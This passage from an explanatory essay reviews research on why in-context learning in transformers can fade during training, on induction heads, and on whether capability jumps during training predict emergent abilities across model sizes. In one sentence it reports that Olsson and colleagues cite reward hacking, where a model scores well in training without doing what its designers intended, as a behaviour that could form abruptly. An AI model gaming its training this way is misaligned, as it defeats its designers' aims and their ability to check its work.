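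In the real task, the hybrid probably has this advantage because it matches a drawing to a label that never varies, while in-context learning has to match two different drawings of the same character. The researchers tested this by making the matching example identical to the query, and in-context learning then lasted in the two-layer model. It also showed no sign of fading in the 12-layer set-up from 2023, but this is weaker evidence because in-context learning had not fully faded in the ordinary comparison run either.

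### When memory overtakes context

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general account of why a model might come to rely on memory rather than context. Its model contains a memory predictor and a context predictor, and for each input it uses whichever has the lower expected error on new data. The memory predictor improves each time it sees an item. The context predictor compares the query with the examples, and its error has a minimum above zero if any example has a misleading label, because attention can't ignore that example completely.

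Suppose there are two possible labels and each item always has the same one. After N sightings of an item, the paper's memory predictor gives the right label a probability of (N + ½)/(N + 1), so its loss is 0.29 nats after one sighting and 0.047 after ten. The context predictor's loss cannot fall below about 0.02 nats under the paper's settings with eight examples, one of them misleading. The memory predictor therefore has the lower loss from the 25th sighting at the latest. Context remains useful for items the model has rarely seen, but longer training leaves fewer of them. This may be why in-context learning fades more slowly when there are more characters.

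Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not settle the case studied in 2023, where both strategies could in principle do equally well. In some of their experiments of that kind, in-context learning lasted. The finding about exact matches suggests one reason for the difference, since the outcome depends on how well a real network can carry out each strategy.

Fading doesn't require induction heads either. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) found fading in a one-layer transformer that never formed induction heads. They explain it as a trade-off between how well a solution predicts and how complex it is.

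The order can also reverse. Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, trained models to predict points on a sine wave from ten example points. The wave's height and position drifted during training, so a memorised wave was useful for a while but never exactly right. When the drift was moderate, the models first relied on a memorised wave and only later learned to use the examples.

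Ku and colleagues argue that a model first adopts the strategy that is easier to learn. One sine wave is easy to memorise, but working out a wave from ten points is difficult. With handwritten characters, matching images is easier than memorising 1,623 labels. When they cut the number of characters to 100, the model memorised first and used context later, as it had with the sine wave. That is good evidence for their explanation of the order. Their runs are weaker evidence about which strategy lasts. In the character task, the model kept using context if the example labels were always right, but each run covered only 6.4 million inputs, and the 2023 model had shown no fading after 16 million.

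### The evidence from language models

The image experiments repeat their data many times. In the 2025 set-up, in-context learning and the hybrid coexist from about 3 million to 20 million training inputs. Over that period, the average number of times each of the 256,000 images has been the query rises from roughly 12 to 78, and the average for each character rises from about 230 to 1,600. The longest runs from 2023 used 1.6 billion inputs and only 32,000 images, so each image was the query about 50,000 times on average.

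Anthropic's models, by contrast, never saw the same data twice, and their token-loss difference did not fall after the jump. This is some evidence against fading, but weaker than it seems. The image models hardly ever saw the same complete input twice either, because the images can be combined in more than 10²⁷ ways. The pairings of characters and labels did recur, just as names, phrases and facts recur in language even if no document does. The token-loss difference could also stay level during a shift to something like the hybrid, because the hybrid benefits from earlier text too.

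*Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) gives direct evidence that repeated text harms copying in language models. The team trained models at Anthropic on 100 billion tokens each, mostly unique, with a small portion repeated many times. When repeats made up 3% of the training tokens, at the most harmful repetition rate, some models copied a passage only as well as ordinary models a third of their size, though their loss on new text was no worse than that of models about 15% smaller. Prefix matching also got worse. In one two-layer model, a head that linked particular tokens seemed to have replaced the induction head entirely, much as in the image experiments. But the study compares models trained on different data, so it doesn't show an ability fading during a training run, and it measured loss instead of few-shot accuracy.

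Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, found an ability that fades during the training of real language models. They gave the model Pythia-1.4B syllogisms of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", and checked whether it gave Z a higher probability than Y. In some tests they replaced X with a random vector that was absent from training. The form of the argument still determines the answer, so the model can answer correctly without having learned anything about X. Accuracy with these random vectors rose early in training and then fell below chance. With ordinary letters, accuracy kept improving and ended up nearly perfect.

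Most users will rarely notice such a loss, because ordinary text contains few tokens that a model has hardly seen. The loss was also easy to reverse in a related model, GPT-2 large, which solved only 2% of these syllogisms with an unseen token. Anand and colleagues trained it for 2,000 more steps, replacing about a tenth of the tokens with random vectors. Its accuracy rose to 92.7%, with almost no change on ordinary syllogisms. The ability may fade because nothing in normal training reinforces it.

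The same researchers also saw a shift from context to memory with familiar words. They studied training snapshots of MultiBERTs, models trained on books and Wikipedia to fill in missing words, and used a small classifier to detect whether a model represented a word as a noun or an adjective. In a sentence like "The happy is dog", the position of "happy" suggests a noun, but its usual meaning suggests an adjective. As training went on, the models relied more on the usual meaning. That gives the right answer for most sentences, so the shift is a change of strategy and not necessarily a loss of ability.

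Other results on language models concern fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. Chan and colleagues deliberately fine-tuned Google's Gemini Nano to memorise certain facts and found that its in-context learning got worse. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) examines why models that have had more initial training forget more when fine-tuned, and attributes this partly to the way the learning rate falls towards the end of the initial training. Neither result shows few-shot learning fading during initial training.

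The image experiments show that a language model's few-shot accuracy on ordinary tasks could rise and then fall in a normal training run, especially where the model sees the same associations very often and can predict them better from memory. None of these studies shows this happening in a language model, though. The experiments are a reason not to assume that in-context learning is permanent, but they don't contradict Anthropic's finding that it can appear suddenly. In the two-layer model, it appeared quickly after a plateau and then faded gradually over millions of inputs.

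## Whether a jump during training predicts jumps between model sizes

Anthropic observed the induction-head phase change within individual training runs, where a jump means that one model changed quickly. Much of the concern about sudden capability gains is about jumps between finished models of different sizes. Such a jump means that a larger model can do something a smaller one can't, and it can occur even if neither model changed quickly during training.

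Olsson and colleagues cited both kinds of jump when they argued that studying the phase change could help with safety. Abilities such as multi-digit addition sometimes form abruptly as a model trains or as models get larger, so dangerous behaviour could too. One example they gave was reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its designers intended. But they thought their own jump most resembled grokking, because both occur during training. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early and only much later starts to answer new ones correctly, often suddenly.

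According to Barez and colleagues, if abilities appear suddenly during training, tests on a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the finished one, and if they appear suddenly as models get larger, trends in small models are a poor guide to large ones. Anthropic's result is direct evidence of the first problem, but it is evidence of the second only if jumps during training predict jumps between model sizes.

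### A flat line from 13 million to 13 billion parameters

Anthropic's own data give reasons to doubt that a jump during training predicts a jump between model sizes. Every model with at least two layers jumped in about the same token window and ended with a token-loss difference near 0.4 nats. The final difference was almost constant across the full-scale models, which cover a thousandfold range of sizes, so someone who tested only the finished models would have seen no sudden gain. When the researchers measured the gain from various earlier positions to the 8,192nd token, small models sometimes gained slightly more than large ones.

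The only break between model sizes is between one layer and two. An ordinary one-layer model can't build the induction circuit, although Aoyama and colleagues cite a proof that leaves an exception for exponentially wider models. Olsson and colleagues suggest this limit may be why one-layer transformers depart from scaling laws, the smooth formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute.

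Other abilities might need more layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers, which depends on the task's difficulty. The paper offers this as a reason why new abilities appear in larger models. The explanation is a good one for tasks that require many steps in sequence, but a model with enough layers may still fail to learn the task. Induction heads need at least two layers, and language models of any practical size have far more.

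Larger models may still be better at using context, despite the flat line. They predicted better at every position, and most of their advantage over small models formed within the first ten tokens. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models may need less information from the text because they know more about the world. The token-loss difference only starts at the 50th token, so it misses this early advantage. A gain of 0.4 nats is also probably harder to achieve when the loss is already low. Few-shot learning depends increasingly on function-vector heads as models grow, so it could change with size while the token-loss difference stays level.

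### How training length could look like size

The line is flat partly because Anthropic trained even its small models for a long time. By the paper's step counts, it trained the 13-million-parameter model on more than 130 billion tokens, or over 10,000 per parameter. Laboratories often train smaller models on less data, which could make the same jump look very different.

Suppose that a lab trains every model on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, and that the jump always happens between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens.

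| Parameters | Training tokens | Where training stops | Final token-loss difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 million | 1 billion | Before the jump | Below 0.15 nats |
| 125 million | 2.5 billion | As the jump begins | About 0.15 |
| 250 million | 5 billion | As the jump ends | About 0.4 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | Well after the jump | About 0.4 |

The larger models would have the ability only because they had trained for longer, and the 50-million-parameter model would gain it too if its training continued. But in a plot against size, the ability would seem to appear abruptly between 125 and 250 million parameters. Neighbouring sizes in a model family often differ by a factor of four or more, so the whole rise could fall between two models.

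The work of Aoyama and colleagues undermines one assumption in this example but supports another, that models of different sizes jump at about the same point if their other settings match. When they added model size to their formula for when induction heads start to form, the exponent for size was −0.003 across 35 models, with a 95% interval from about −0.13 to 0.13. A tenfold increase in size would therefore probably shift the start by no more than about a third.

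The assumption that the jump always starts at 2.5 billion tokens is much weaker. Under the formula, doubling the number of sequences in each update delays the start by about 55%, and doubling the length of each sequence delays it by about 30%. The Pythia models were trained on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per update, so the formula predicts a start at about 0.8 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is the entire training run of a 41-million-parameter model. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, the predicted start is at about 46 million tokens, the entire run of a 2.3-million-parameter model. The apparent size threshold would therefore depend heavily on settings unrelated to model size.

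Aoyama and colleagues found that varying the share of passages with repeated word pairs changed how steeply the induction scores rose but had no significant effect on when they began to rise. Induction heads did not form at all with sequences of 16 tokens or fewer.

But differences in training length can't explain most of the published jumps between model sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) points out that many model families, including GPT-3, use the same number of training examples for every size.

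### Emergence with scale and the choice of metric

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a set of arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition, GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero, as did Google's LaMDA models with fewer than 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters. GPT-3's developers had thought their model's architecture or training objective might explain its failure, but PaLM succeeded without the changes they had proposed.

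The size at which an ability appears varies between model families. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo make the best-known objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argue that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. If an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, the probability of a fully correct answer is p⁵.

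| Chance of getting each token right | Fully correct answers | Average wrong tokens per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls in equal steps, while the share of fully correct answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the rise look more sudden, because a model with a true score of 0.2% will usually get none of 100 questions right.

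Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they used more test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first.

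Schaeffer is sceptical that capabilities jump as models get larger. He told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that bigger models perform better, but that there is no evidence that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts. He was comparing different models, not discussing changes during training.

The objection doesn't apply to the induction-head jump. The token-loss difference is an average of continuous losses, so it has no threshold below which gradual progress could go unseen. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument starts from a per-token loss that falls smoothly as models grow, whereas in Anthropic's runs the per-token losses themselves changed abruptly during training. Because that change happened over training, it doesn't refute their argument about model size. A continuous measure can still give a misleading idea of what has changed, as HAPAX showed when the jump disappeared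 from passages where copying could not help.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted abruptly and together. This is further evidence that scoring rules don't cause every jump, but small models alone can't show what happens as models grow.

A jump in the final score can still matter when the underlying measure improves smoothly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if it improves continuously under a finer metric. For safety, the answer should depend on which outcome matters. A program with one wrong line may not run, so a model's ability to write harmful code could become useful suddenly even if its error rate falls steadily. The finer metric might give some warning, but it may not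 show when the jump will come. Wei and colleagues found that loss improved on six BIG-Bench tasks while scores were still near chance, but they could not use this to predict the model size at which scores would rise.

### Loss as a common measure of progress

A model's loss falls as it trains, and larger models reach a lower loss on the same data. If an ability depends only on loss, a threshold during training should also appear as a threshold in model size. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested this idea on models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. They saved a snapshot about every 43 billion tokens and ran 12 tests on each.

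The three models' scores followed nearly the same curve when plotted against loss. On eight tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which cover exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed gradually. Another 28 models, with at most 6 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, remained close to chance on those four tests.

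Du and colleagues also replaced accuracy with continuous metrics on the two sets of exam questions. The probability of the correct option still began to rise only below the threshold. The Brier score, which measures the squared error in a model's probabilities, started to improve earlier. But a model can improve its Brier score just by guessing less confidently, so the probability of the correct option is better evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that LaMDA's jumps on some BIG-Bench tasks vanished under the Brier score, so the choice of metric explains some jumps but not others.

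This is the best evidence that a threshold seen during training can also appear as models get larger, but it is limited. The shared curve holds for a fixed dataset, tokenizer and architecture, and scores bend upwards at the threshold rather than jump. Published results for the LLaMA models also mostly followed a shared curve, but early in training the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller ones with the same loss.

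The induction-head jump doesn't fit the pattern of models of different sizes jumping at the same loss. Before the jump, loss fell faster in Anthropic's large models than in its small ones, so the large models probably reached the jump at a lower loss. Du and colleagues' loss threshold of 2.2 is also unlikely to mark the induction-head jump, because their first snapshot came at about 43 billion tokens, probably long after induction heads had formed.

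Barez and colleagues describe a theory that could explain both patterns. In the quantisation model of scaling, a model acquires many separate skills, and it acquires more of them if it is larger or trained for longer. Each skill can appear suddenly, but the average loss still falls smoothly because the skills differ in how often they help predict the training data. Copying is useful so often that models of every size would learn it early, which would explain why the ability jumps during training but not between model sizes. Rarer skills might appear only in large models or after very long runs. If this is right, the flat line in Anthropic's data is a poor guide to rarer abilities, including most of the dangerous ones.

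### Differences between runs of the same size

Most comparisons between sizes use one trained model per size, so chance can affect the results. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets their starting weights and other random choices. On addition problems longer than those in training, the results fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average. The clusters remained under a continuous metric, the highest loss on any single token of the answer.

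Results like these can make a gradual change in the odds of success look like a sudden gain. If 40% of runs succeed at one size and 60% at the next, a laboratory that trains one model of each size has a 36% chance of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed. The laboratory would need many runs at each size to tell this apart from a real threshold.

Chance seems to matter much less for induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues trained models under six combinations of batch size and sequence length, with three seeds each, and the point at which the heads started to form typically varied by only 2–16% between seeds. Anthropic trained each of its models once, but this consistency makes it unlikely that the shared window arose by chance.

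### Testing small models for longer

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds up under different metrics, prompts and subsets of the test, and if researchers can identify the mechanism. The evidence for a mechanism behind the induction-head jump is unusually strong, but it only explains a change during training. A laboratory could test whether an apparent size threshold is really due to training length by training its smaller models for longer. In the worked example above, this would make the threshold disappear. If the small models still failed after much longer training, size would be a more plausible explanation.

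Predicting a threshold before anyone has trained the larger model is harder. Barez and colleagues describe one method that has had some success. Researchers fine-tune small models on the task, which makes the ability appear in less capable models. They then measure how large this shift is for different amounts of fine-tuning data to predict whether the ability will appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. This forecast doesn't depend on observing a jump during training. Nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning of new abilities is retrospective, since researchers usually identify the mechanism in a finished model and then look for it in earlier snapshots.
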